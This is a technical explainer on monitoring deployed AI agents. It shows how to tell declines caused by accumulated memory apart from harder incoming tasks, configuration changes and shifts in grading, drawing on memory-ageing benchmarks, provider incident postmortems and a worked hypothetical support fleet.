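# Separating accumulation effects from input drift when monitoring deployed agents

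## Why a fall in an agent's success rate has several possible causes

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools, keep memory and carry out tasks. Businesses run agents for months on work like answering customers or maintaining code, and the people responsible for an agent usually track its success rate, the share of tasks it completes correctly. That rate may fall because the agent has got worse, for example if notes it wrote in March mislead it in August. It may also fall because customers have started asking harder questions, in which case a new copy of the agent would do just as badly.

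Operators have no settled way to tell these cases apart. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They listed detecting degradation and drift among the barriers to monitoring AI systems after release, and setting performance baselines among the gaps.

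### How an agent carries memory from one task to the next

A language model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while an agent is in service. Most of what changes is text. For example, when a support agent receives a ticket, its software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, the ticket and any stored material that looks relevant. The model works through the ticket, calling tools such as an order database, and the agent then saves notes for future use. Because its stored material has changed, the agent is slightly different when it handles the next ticket.

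*Using agent memory*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic for developers who run agents on its servers, describes one arrangement. By default, each session starts with an empty context, and whatever the agent built up is lost when the session ends. To carry information over, the developer attaches a memory store, a directory of up to 2,000 text files that the agent reads and edits with ordinary file tools. The files typically hold user preferences, project conventions and earlier mistakes. Several sessions can share one store, so an agent working for one customer can read a note from another customer's ticket.

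Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write this loop as a formula:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

Here M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is the dialogue of that session, U is the rule the system uses to write to memory, and θ stands for the model, prompts and settings behind that rule. Even if an operator holds θ constant, M will change because new dialogue keeps coming in.

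### Four things that can change after deployment

**Accumulated state** is everything the agent carries from earlier tasks into later ones, including notes, summaries, stored lessons, retrieved records and conversation history. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an error in a static store affects only one lookup, whereas errors in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting persist and add up.

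**Task input** is the request an agent receives from outside, excluding anything the agent adds from its own memory. The model's prompt contains both the customer's question and the notes the agent retrieves from memory, so someone who monitors whole prompts may see a large change when only the notes have grown.

The tasks people give an agent can change substantially within six months. Anthropic (2025) compared 200,000 internal transcripts of its coding agent, Claude Code, from February and August 2025. Average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Requests to build new features grew from 14.3% to 36.9% of use, and design or planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Better models may account for part of the shift, but engineers also described starting with simple questions and handing over more complex work as their trust grew. If an agent has memory, harder tasks then tend to arrive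 as the memory fills up, which makes it difficult to tell which of the two caused a fall in the success rate.

**Configuration** means the model version, instructions, tools and settings, which the operator or the provider can change. In spring 2026 some users of Claude Code complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, and an added instruction to write less. Each change reached different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation", and the company's tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive, which is hard to distinguish from outside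 from a memory that has gone bad over months of use.

**The environment and the scoring** are the remaining source of change. The environment is the set of systems and rules the agent works within, such as a booking page or a refund policy. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), a test in which the rules change partway through an episode, the six models that had risen above chance lost an average of 26.9 points of accuracy in the first batch after the change. At the end, they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier plateau.

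How the environment presents a change can matter as much as the change itself. *EnvOS* (2026) tested agents in software that changes while they work. On clinic bookings, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 0 of 16 tasks with no extra help, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source again, and 15 of 16 when the interface displayed the updated value. *EnvOS* also names a cause unrelated to the agent's work, a grader that scored the episode wrongly. If a support manager tightens the definition of a resolved ticket, the success rate will fall overnight even though every agent answers exactly as before.

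These four sources need separate checks, but one can act through another. If a company changes its refund limit and the agent's notes still hold the old figure, a change in the environment has made the agent's memory stale. Zhu and colleagues classify this kind of failure as event-driven ageing, which they distinguish from ageing caused by the growth of stored material alone.

People use "drift" for nearly any decline, which obscures the differences between these causes. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) applies the word to progressive degradation over long interaction and reports task success of 50.6% in drifting systems and 87.3% in stable ones. Those figures come from a simulation, so they are not evidence about real agents. The paper also defines drift as departure from a workflow's own first 20 interactions, and on live traffic that comparison would not separate harder tasks from other causes.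 *Input drift* is narrower and means a change over time in the distribution of task inputs, including changes in difficulty that no recorded feature shows.

### An invented support fleet

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a fleet of customer-support agents that correctly resolve 84.0% of their tickets in month 1 and 71.6% in month 6, a fall of 12.4 percentage points. The operator has pinned the configuration, so the model version, instructions, tools and settings stay the same throughout. The agents measured all started with empty memory at the beginning of month 1, and they handle enough tickets that chance does not explain the fall. We set aside the environment and the scoring for now.

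Suppose a customer support agent succeeds less often in month 6 than in month 1. Its memory could explain the whole fall. Customers still ask for the same kinds of things, but the agent's notes have filled with near-duplicates and half-right lessons, so when it handles a refund it now finds three entries about refund limits, two of them wrong. The fall could also come entirely from a change in what customers ask for. The notes are harmless in this case, but customers who used to ask for password resets now bring billing disputes.

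To compare the accounts, call an agent *fresh* if it has the pinned configuration and an empty starting state, and *aged* if it has the same configuration and the state it built up in deployment. Month 1 can stand for the fresh agent, although by the end of that month an agent already holds some notes. The invented fleet then looks like this:

| Agent and tickets | If only memory decayed | If only tickets got harder |
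|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent, month-1 tickets (observed) | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Aged agent, month-6 tickets (observed) | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Fresh agent, month-6 tickets (not observed) | 84.0% | 71.6% |
| Aged agent, month-1 tickets (not observed) | 71.6% | 84.0% |

The accounts agree on everything the operator has seen. They differ only about combinations of agent and tickets that never occurred.

### The two counterfactual questions

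The success curve does not show how a fresh agent would do on today's tasks or how today's agent would do on the old tasks. Both cases are counterfactual, meaning that they did not happen.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the missing numbers. Let F be the success rate, in percent, that a fresh agent would have on the month-6 tickets. The observed change then splits into two parts:

71.6 − 84.0 = (F − 84.0) + (71.6 − F)

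The bracket (F − 84.0) is the effect of the change in tickets on an agent with no memory. The bracket (71.6 − F) is the *accumulation effect*, the difference in quality between an agent with its accumulated state and one without it, on the same tasks and configuration. Every value of F satisfies the equation. At F = 84.0, memory explains the whole fall, and at F = 71.6, the change in tickets does. F could also be below 71.6, which would mean that memory is helping and the tickets have become harder than the curve suggests.

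Running today's agent on the month-1 tickets gives a success rate, G, and the accumulation effect on those tickets is G − 84.0. This may differ from the effect on today's tickets, 71.6 − F, because six months of notes might hurt the agent's performance on simple password resets but help it in a billing dispute.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) likewise proposes matched comparisons between an agent that keeps its state and one that has been reset, to isolate what the accumulated memory contributes.

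In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the US energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. During that period the company was heading for collapse, the volume of mail was surging and the topics were becoming more sensitive. The cumulative count of violations, such as leaks of private information, rose as the agent's memory grew, but it also rose for a version of the agent with no memory. A cumulative count can only go up, so the rise alone proves little about either agent, and because it also occurred without memory, it can't be read as a memory effect. Memory did cause some violations, though, which the team found when they held the test messages fixed.

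*MemGuard* (2026) provides a milder example, in which agents with and without memory ran through the same streams of tasks. The efficiency of the agent without memory also varied along the stream, which the paper attributes mainly to natural variation in task difficulty.

Logs from live products are even harder to interpret, because no version without memory runs alongside for comparison. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Users may have been attempting more ambitious tasks, the user base was growing and changing, and the product was improving. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not measure these changes separately.

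### Why the repair depends on the cause

An operator who blames memory will probably order a *reset*, which deletes the accumulated state or restores an earlier copy. If harder tickets caused the fall, a reset won't make them easier. It will also discard whatever the agents had learned about regular customers and the product's quirks, so the success rate may drop further.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much the effect of memory can differ between models. In the study, coding agents managed their own memory over 400 steps of abstract puzzles. At the end, GPT-5.5 scored 68% with its memory and 78% without it, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 48% with memory and 40% without. If a reset returned each agent to its score without memory, GPT-5.5 would gain ten percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 would lose eight.

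An operator who blames a change in the incoming tickets may write new instructions for billing disputes, add a tool, or pay for a stronger model. If the cause is a stored note with the wrong refund limit, these changes leave the note in memory, and the agent can retrieve it on the next refund. The new instructions might happen to override some bad notes, but the operator won't know which ones they missed. If the operator resets the memory and rewrites the instructions in the same week, the success rate may well recover, but the operator won't know which change to keep.

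A steady success rate is ambiguous too. If it stays at 84.0% for six months, nothing may have changed, or easier tickets may have offset the effect of the agent's worsening memory.

### Why watching one agent for longer does not help

*Tenure* is the time since an agent was started with fresh state. In the invented fleet, agents always work on month-1 tickets in their first month of tenure and month-6 tickets in their sixth, so the operator never sees six months of notes applied to month-1 tickets. For any single agent, tenure equals the calendar date minus a fixed start date, so the calendar date can explain any pattern in that agent's results as well as tenure can.

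A second year of records, or ten times as many tickets, would give a more precise curve of the success rate but would not show what caused its shape. To find the cause, the operator needs variation that the passage of time alone does not supply: agents deployed for different lengths of time working in the same month, the same tickets handled with different memories, or a deliberate change to memory on a known date. Three older methods address parts of the problem. Drift detection tests whether incoming data have changed, age-period-cohort analysis compares groups that started at different times, and interrupted time series analysis estimates the effect of a sudden change from the record before and after it.

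## What accumulated state does to an agent when the tasks are held fixed

In a live service, an agent's memory grows while its tasks change. Researchers can separate the two effects by repeating the same test as the memory fills, so that any lasting change in the score must come from what the agent has stored. The size and shape of that change determine which monitoring methods can work. For example, a straight line fitted to monthly success rates will mislead an operator if memory helps for two months and then starts to hurt.

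### The same questions from session 8 to session 50

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench, a benchmark that simulates a user talking to an assistant over many sessions. Its six scenarios cover research, everyday life, project decisions, software planning, a personal notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. The main experiments use histories of 50 sessions, about 122,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first eight sessions the user mentions facts such as their library membership number, 46912. Later sessions add similar facts about other people, such as an uncle's membership number.

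The team froze the memory at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50 and asked the same questions about those facts each time. A program compared the answers with a key. The team tested ten memory systems this way and ran some further tests on histories of 200 sessions.

The team tested whether a longer history makes the same question harder to answer, whatever memory the agent uses. They gave a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, the full text of the histories in place of a memory, and it answered 99.0% of the questions correctly across all checkpoints. The histories still contained the answers at session 50, so an agent that did worse by then had failed to store, find or use them.

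The pace of decline doesn't predict how quickly real agents will decline, though, because the conversations are synthetic and the team packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50.

### Four ways a memory can fail

Zhu and colleagues sort the failures into four mechanisms. *Compression* loses information because a memory system must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. They measure it as the share of test facts that are no longer in memory at session 50. In *interference*, the right fact is still stored but similar material crowds it out. They measure this as the fall in accuracy on facts that the memory still contains.

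*Revision* failures happen when a value has changed but the agent answers with an old version. *Maintenance* losses follow an operation on the agent itself, which in the experiments was changing the model that writes the memory.

Four of the memory systems show how much the design matters. Naive RAG (for retrieval-augmented generation) keeps every message and searches the archive when a question comes in. MemoryOS also keeps the conversation and adds topic summaries and a user profile. Consolidating keeps the latest session word for word and folds everything older into a summary of limited length. In the self-managed system, the model keeps a notebook and can add, rewrite or delete notes after each session. With GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, the losses were as follows:

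| Memory system | Facts lost from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed values answered with another version | Extra facts lost after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | 0% | 37 points | 54% | no model to swap |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
| Self-managed | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |

Naive RAG never loses a fact, yet its accuracy on the test facts fell from about 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. By then a search often failed to bring up the right entry, or brought up someone else's. Consolidating has nearly the opposite problem. It almost always knows the latest version of a value that keeps changing, but it has dropped nearly every fact the user mentioned only once. (Its 17-point interference figure rests on the few facts that survived.)

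Two companies with different memory designs could therefore run the same model on the same tickets and see different symptoms. One company's agents might quote last month's refund limit, while the other's might forget which plan a customer is on. An accumulation effect measured on one memory design is weak evidence of the effects in another.

### A new model on an old memory

At session 30, Zhu and colleagues switched to a different model for all later updates to the stored memory, while the original model kept answering the questions. In a second run of the same history, the original model did both jobs throughout. The difference between the two runs at session 50 is the effect of the swap.

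The result would be easy to misread without the control run, because some memories lose most of their contents even when the model isn't swapped. A notebook kept by GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, had lost 76% of the test facts by session 50 with no swap. When GPT-6 Luna took over at session 30, the notebook retained 21 points more of its early facts than in the control run. When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook retained 18 points less than without the swap. Individual histories varied widely around both averages, with standard deviations of 30 and 25 points.

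A newer model doesn't always maintain a memory better than an older one. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a Consolidating memory from Claude Haiku 4.5, the swap lowered the score by 64 points. Haiku 5.5 also does badly with this design when it works alone, losing 88% of the facts, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. After a swap, most of the memories that rewrite themselves moved towards the level the new model reaches on its own, while the searchable stores hardly changed.

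A model swap of this kind is a configuration change that affects quality through accumulated state. The harm comes from the new model's later updates to that state, so quality can keep falling after the day of the upgrade, and an operator could easily mistake the decline for ordinary ageing.

### Wrong answers that look normal

An agent that has lost a fact may give a wrong answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In AgingBench, as the accuracy of Naive RAG with GPT-4o mini fell, the model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave another person's value. The instructions asked for only a name or a number, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge discourages the model from answering "unknown". But they also tried requests like drafting an email to the user's nutritionist, where the agent could have asked for the missing name. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a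 minority asked the user a question.

They traced one fact through two memories. In session 4, the user mentioned being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, which GPT-4o mini recorded in its notebook as a "store". By session 12, when asked about the user's favourite cosmetics, the agent was naming the brand a neighbour liked. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five, none of which contained the fact.

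GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary instead and answered correctly until session 30. But the line about the brand had moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. When the summary outgrew its word limit, the software cut text from the end, and by session 35 the line had disappeared.

Both memories could lose facts abruptly even though nothing outside the agent had changed that day, so a sudden drop in quality doesn't necessarily have a sudden outside cause. The same losses can look like a smooth decline when averaged over many facts and agents.

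Stored material can also change what an agent does without making anything the agent writes false. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied whether personal details in memory affect the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. For instance, an agent whose memory mentions that the user likes to skim novels might choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalogue.

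They ran each of 105 scenarios with no memory, with five or six neutral memories, and with the same number of memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift. They then looked at the settings that mattered for the task and counted how many had moved from the value chosen without memory to a worse one:

r = (settings that moved to a worse value) / (settings that matter)

drift = r(biased memory) − r(neutral memory)

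GPT-5.4 had a degradation rate of 50.0% with biased memories and 7.0% with neutral ones, so its drift, the difference between the two, was 43.0 percentage points. Across eight models, the rates were 38% to 83% with biased memories and 5% to 12% with neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral rate removes the effect of extra text, which a comparison between an agent with memory and one without would include. That effect was small here, and most of the degradation came from what the memories contained.

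Some of the effect came from wording that the memories happened to share with the tool's settings. The team removed this overlap by pairing each set of memories with a different scenario. After this change, 85% of the drift remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

Dabas and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst case. An automated process revised the scenarios over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible, so the figures don't show how often drift happens in deployment. They also don't show how drift grows with time, because the benchmark used fixed sets of memories.

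The experiment shows a kind of harm that may not show up in a success rate. In the invented fleet, an agent might start skipping a verification step because its notes record a regular customer's impatience, and the tickets would still count as resolved.

### Gains that turn into losses

Accumulated memory can improve an agent's performance at first and then reduce it. Zhang and colleagues let agents write lessons from past tasks and kept testing them as the lessons accumulated. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined through step 100. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents scored 0.64 with a memory built from 8 examples but 0.20 with one built from 128, which was the same as with no memory.

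The coding agents that managed their own memory over 400 steps of puzzles followed the same pattern:

| Model | Without memory | Highest score with memory | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so measuring from the peak probably exaggerates the drop somewhat. This is a concern for GPT-5.5, whose peak is only two points above its score without memory. Luck seems much less likely to explain the 22-point falls of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

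Zhang and colleagues also tested seven published memory frameworks with two models on three benchmarks, and every framework's performance declined from its peak in at least one setting.

The result can therefore depend on when the operator runs the test. Suppose the invented fleet's memory helped in months 2 and 3 but had become harmful by month 6. A comparison of fresh and aged agents in month 2 would have shown a benefit, and the operator might have stopped checking. A comparison in month 6 would show harm, but not that an earlier version of the memory had been worth keeping.

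### What repeated rewriting does to a memory

The decline might simply reflect bad experience, with agents learning from their own failures. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the agent correct solutions. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved with 100% accuracy when it had no memory, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions to those same puzzles, updating its memory after each one. After ten rounds it solved 52.6% of them. (In their abstract they describe this as failing on 54% of the puzzles, but their results show accuracy falling to about that level.)

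When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons in one pass over all the solutions, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the memory.

Bad luck alone also doesn't explain why scores fell with repeated updates, because they didn't fall in the one-pass version. A model will tend to score lower the next time on puzzles picked because it got them all right, but that would have lowered scores in both versions.

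The team then ran the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The 58.5% may be slightly too high, since the team chose puzzles that the model had solved without memory. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between 55.1% and 38.5%, because the agent had a memory in both cases.

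The same contrast appeared in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. Agents that updated their memory batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents that processed the same records all at once.

To find out which part of the updating did the damage, the team changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its memory:

| How the agent updated its memory | Accuracy at step 400 |
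|---|---|
| Rewrite lessons in place (the default) | 43.2% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but never edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons only, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting lessons in place is the most damaging single step, but their results seem to support this only loosely. Banning edits gained 20.8 points when the agent could still delete lessons, but just 6.8 when it could only add them. Hiding earlier lessons from the add-only agent gained another 20.0 points. The influence of old lessons on new ones may therefore matter about as much as editing does.

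Prompt length was not the main problem. When the team padded the prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points.

In another of their experiments, the agent repeatedly wrote lessons from one narrow family of puzzles. It still solved exact repeats of those puzzles but did much worse on simple variations. A support agent could likewise do well on old tickets it has already learned from and fail on new ones that differ only a little, so a test that uses only familiar tickets might miss this kind of damage.

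### How a deleted error can return

Some mistakes can persist after the note that contained them is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction* and describe it as a loop. An agent draws a faulty rule from its experience, stores it and follows it on later tasks, so the records of those tasks contain the mistaken actions. When the agent next reviews its records for lessons, it can write the same faulty rule again.

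An agent in the invented fleet might wrongly adopt a rule that all refunds need a manager's approval, and send a dozen refund tickets to a manager. If the operator deletes the rule, those tickets remain in the agent's history. The next time the agent summarises its history, it may well arrive at the same rule.

Wang and colleagues ran agents through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, they froze the agents' memory and tested them on a fixed set of other tasks. In one comparison, all the agents could write guidance for the current task, but some discarded it afterwards while others stored it for later. The agents that discarded it did better in all four settings, though the gap varied widely. With Llama 4 Scout on ALFWorld, they succeeded on 54.7% of the test tasks, against 26.7% for those that stored it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

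This is good evidence that storing the guidance did harm. It doesn't show that the loop caused the harm, because an agent that kept rereading one bad rule would also do worse.

The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. The team flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on test tasks where they had retrieved it. In most of six settings, rules that descended from flagged rules were more likely to be flagged themselves, and the largest gap was 55 points. But a harmless rule will look harmful if agents retrieve it mainly on hard tasks. Wang and colleagues point this out, and operators have the same trouble separating the effects of memory from task difficulty in live tickets.

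### Agents whose memory helps or stays stable

An agent with a harmful memory loop may still do better than one with no memory. Wang and colleagues also tested a simple agent with no memory on three benchmarks with three models. In all nine combinations, agents that stored rules and summaries did better on average, with a mean success rate of 49.0% against 40.6% for the agent with no memory. Agents that stored raw records of their past attempts did better still, at 53.5%.

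Zhang and colleagues likewise found large benefits from raw records. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with records of past attempts in its prompt. Two methods that condense those records into reusable guidance, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet, reached only 65% and 58%. Agents that could choose between keeping raw records and writing lessons mostly kept the records, and they generally did better than agents that had to turn every experience into a lesson.

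Raw records also have limits. They keep growing, and AgingBench shows what can happen to a searchable archive as similar entries accumulate.

Some agents in AgingBench barely declined. Claude Haiku 5.5 with a self-managed notebook answered 97% of the fact questions correctly at session 8 and 92% at session 50. With the full history in its prompt, it scored 97% at both sessions. GPT-4o mini, also given the full history, fell from 93% to 8%, so in this case using a better model removed nearly all of the decline.

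A better model helped much less when the search was the problem. With Naive RAG, Haiku 5.5 still lost 29 points, compared with 37 for GPT-4o mini.

An operator therefore can't assume even the sign of the accumulation effect.

### A simulated decline that mixes two causes

*Agent Drift* reports much worse results, based on 847 workflows that Rath simulated. Rath modelled the agents on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, and the simulation's rules determined which answers were correct. The discussion of limitations is confusing about the source of the data, because Rath describes it as coming from "enterprise applications in financial services" and refers to observation windows of up to 18 months.

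Rath reports a 42% relative fall in task success, or 36.7 percentage points. Rath sorted workflows by a stability score and compared those that had drifted with those that had stayed stable, so the figure isn't the average effect of running an agent for longer. The score partly depends on how often humans had to step in, so some link between a low score and poor performance was likely from the start.

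Rath's explanations also mix effects of accumulated state with something closer to input drift. Two involve accumulated state: old material may clutter the prompt, and an agent's early habits may reinforce themselves as its outputs become its later inputs. But Rath also lists distributional shift, in which the inputs move further from the data the model was trained on. An operator therefore couldn't tell from a diagnosis of "agent drift" in this sense whether to repair the memory or prepare for different tasks.

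### Amount stored and time elapsed

The experiments with real models measure accumulation in sessions, steps or examples, not months. This matters because an agent's *dose*, the amount of experience it has stored, can grow at different rates over the same period.

Zhu and colleagues varied one kind of dose while holding the length of the history at 200 sessions. They changed how many times the user revised a value, such as the name of their current coworking space, and then asked for the latest version. The agent used Naive RAG and GPT-6 Luna:

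| Versions of the value in the history | Correct answers at session 200 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 97% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 30 | 32% |

On values that never changed, accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% in every case. Every agent had been through the same number of sessions, so neither age nor session count can explain the fall in accuracy on values that did change. The number of old versions competing with the current one did vary. Accuracy held up well until there were more versions than a single search could return, then dropped steeply.

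Two agents in the invented fleet could start on the same day and change very differently over time. One might handle refunds under rules that change every week, while the other resets passwords under a rule that has never changed. If the operator records only tenure, the two will look identical. Total ticket count might not distinguish them either, since the harm in this experiment came from repeated revisions of the same value.

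Sometimes the amount of accumulated state hardly matters. When Dabas and colleagues varied the share of an agent's memories that were biased, even a small share produced nearly the maximum drift. In such a case, harm could appear as soon as the agent writes one bad note, whether in its first week or its sixth month.

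## What to record from the first day of deployment

To separate the causes of a decline later, an operator has to start keeping records before the decline appears. An operator who notices a decline in month 6 can't copy the memory an agent had in month 1. By then the agent has rewritten its notes, the provider may have changed some settings, and nobody remembers why a colleague reset one of the agents.

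### A record for each task

| What to record | Confusion that arises without it |
|---|---|
| Date and time of the task | A sudden change on one day looks like gradual ageing |
| The agent's start date and last reset | A bad month for every agent looks like a decline in the old ones |
| Tasks and memory writes since the last reset | Time in service stands in for the amount stored |
| Task input, kept apart from retrieved notes | Longer notes look like harder requests |
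| Full configuration version | An upgrade looks like a memory effect |
| Outcome, effort and scoring method | Stricter scoring looks like worse work |
| Reason for each reset | A chance recovery looks like a successful repair |

Additions, edits and deletions in the agent's memory should have separate counts, because one rewrite can remove more than weeks of additions put in. If a reset restores an earlier copy of the memory, the task and write counts should resume from their values when that copy was made, not from zero. If several agents share a memory store, the store needs its own count, since an agent that has handled ten tickets may be reading notes from ten thousand tickets.

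The agent's software handles the customer's text and the retrieved notes separately, but a log of finished prompts merges them. If the log records each note's identifier and version number, the operator can later check whether the failed refund tickets share a note. The customer's first message should have its own field, because later messages partly depend on how the agent replied.

The configuration version should include the model's name, instructions, tool definitions, reasoning setting, software release and serving platform, as well as the models that write and search the memory. An instruction file is configuration if only engineers edit it, and accumulated state if the agent edits it for itself. If both edit the same file, the log should show who made each change.

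Tool calls are easy to count, and they can show extra work that a success rate misses. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Assunção (2026) had coding agents fix 22 maintenance tasks with an outdated instruction left in place, corrected or removed, while the code and the task stayed the same. Compared with the correct version, an outdated test command raised the number of tool calls Claude Sonnet 5.5 made by a third, or roughly two per run, which a success rate would not have shown. Agents generally recovered from the immediate failure, but none repaired the file, so the next run would have the same problem. The other two outdated instructions made no detectable difference to effort.

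Outcomes also need a fixed waiting time. If the company counts a ticket as failed when the customer reopens it, a ticket from month 1 has had months to fail, while one from last week has had only a few days. Scoring every ticket after the same delay, say 14 days, removes this difference.

The reason for each reset is worth recording because operators tend to reset an agent after a bad week, and an ordinary week afterward will look like a recovery.

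### Changes on the provider's side

Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints in spring 2026 shows how detailed a configuration record has to be. The three changes had these dates:

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
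| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Between early March and 20 April, someone using Opus 4.6 on the default settings could have worked under five different configurations: no change, the first change alone, the first two together, the second alone, and the third alone. All five would have had the same label in a log that recorded only the model's name.

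The deletion bug could have misled an operator who tried a reset. It began only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a new session would have worked normally at first. The reset would have seemed to help, and the operator might have blamed the agent's memory for a fault in the surrounding software.

Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, partly because an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. The company found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. This account comes entirely from the company responsible for the faults, and Fortune (2026) reported that some users remained distrustful.

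An earlier case involved no change to the product. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs at Anthropic. One bug, starting on 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

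The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. In a fleet of agents, this could look as if two or three had got worse over time while the others were fine. The share of requests affected also differed greatly between platforms. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, the bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. An operator who had pinned every available setting could still have had this problem, and a record of the platform would have been one of the few clues.

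The first public explanation of a provider incident can also be incomplete. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's incident page *Model output quality* listed two resolved bugs while the company was still investigating. The postmortem eight days later described three. Operators should therefore keep provider incidents in a separate dated list that they can later correct and match to their task records.

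OpenAI investigated its coding agent, Codex, and found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). The team instead blamed several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation by replacing part of it with a summary, so a product change may have acted through accumulated state.

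### When the judge changes

An operator with too many tickets for people to read may use a language model to grade the agent's answers. If that model changes, the agent's score can fall even though its answers are as good as before.

The remedy is to freeze the judge, which means keeping its model, instructions and scoring rules the same, and to rescore a sample of old outputs whenever a new judge comes in. The invented fleet's figures of 84.0% and 71.6% come from a frozen judge. Suppose the operator had instead moved to a newer, stricter judge in month 4. They could check its effect by having both judges grade 500 random outputs from month 1 and 500 from month 6:

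| Outputs graded | Frozen judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from month 1 | 420 correct (84.0%) | 388 correct (77.6%) |
| 500 from month 6 | 358 correct (71.6%) | 326 correct (65.2%) |

A dashboard that switched judges in month 4 would show a fall from 84.0% to 65.2%, or 18.8 percentage points. The new judge scores the same month-1 outputs 6.4 points lower than the old judge did, so 6.4 points of that fall are false degradation caused by the switch. With either judge used throughout, the fall is 12.4 points.

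In this example, the new judge lowers both months' scores by the same amount. In practice, it might fail many more billing disputes than password resets, and a correction based on month-1 tickets would then be wrong for month 6. The operator should therefore rescore outputs from both periods if the old judge is still available.

Grading the same outputs twice is also more precise than grading two separate samples. Suppose that on the month-1 outputs the new judge fails 40 answers that the frozen judge passed, and passes 8 that it failed. For n outputs, with b verdicts changing one way and c the other, the standard error of the difference is

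SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the judge's effect runs from 3.7 to 9.1 points. With two independent samples of 500, the margin would be 4.9 points on each side instead of 2.7.

Rescoring only works if the operator has stored each output with the rules and order details that applied at the time. Otherwise, an answer that correctly quoted the refund limit in month 1 will look wrong in month 6 if the limit has changed. If a provider hosts the judge's model and plans to retire it, the operator should have the old judge and its replacement grade a common sample while both are available.

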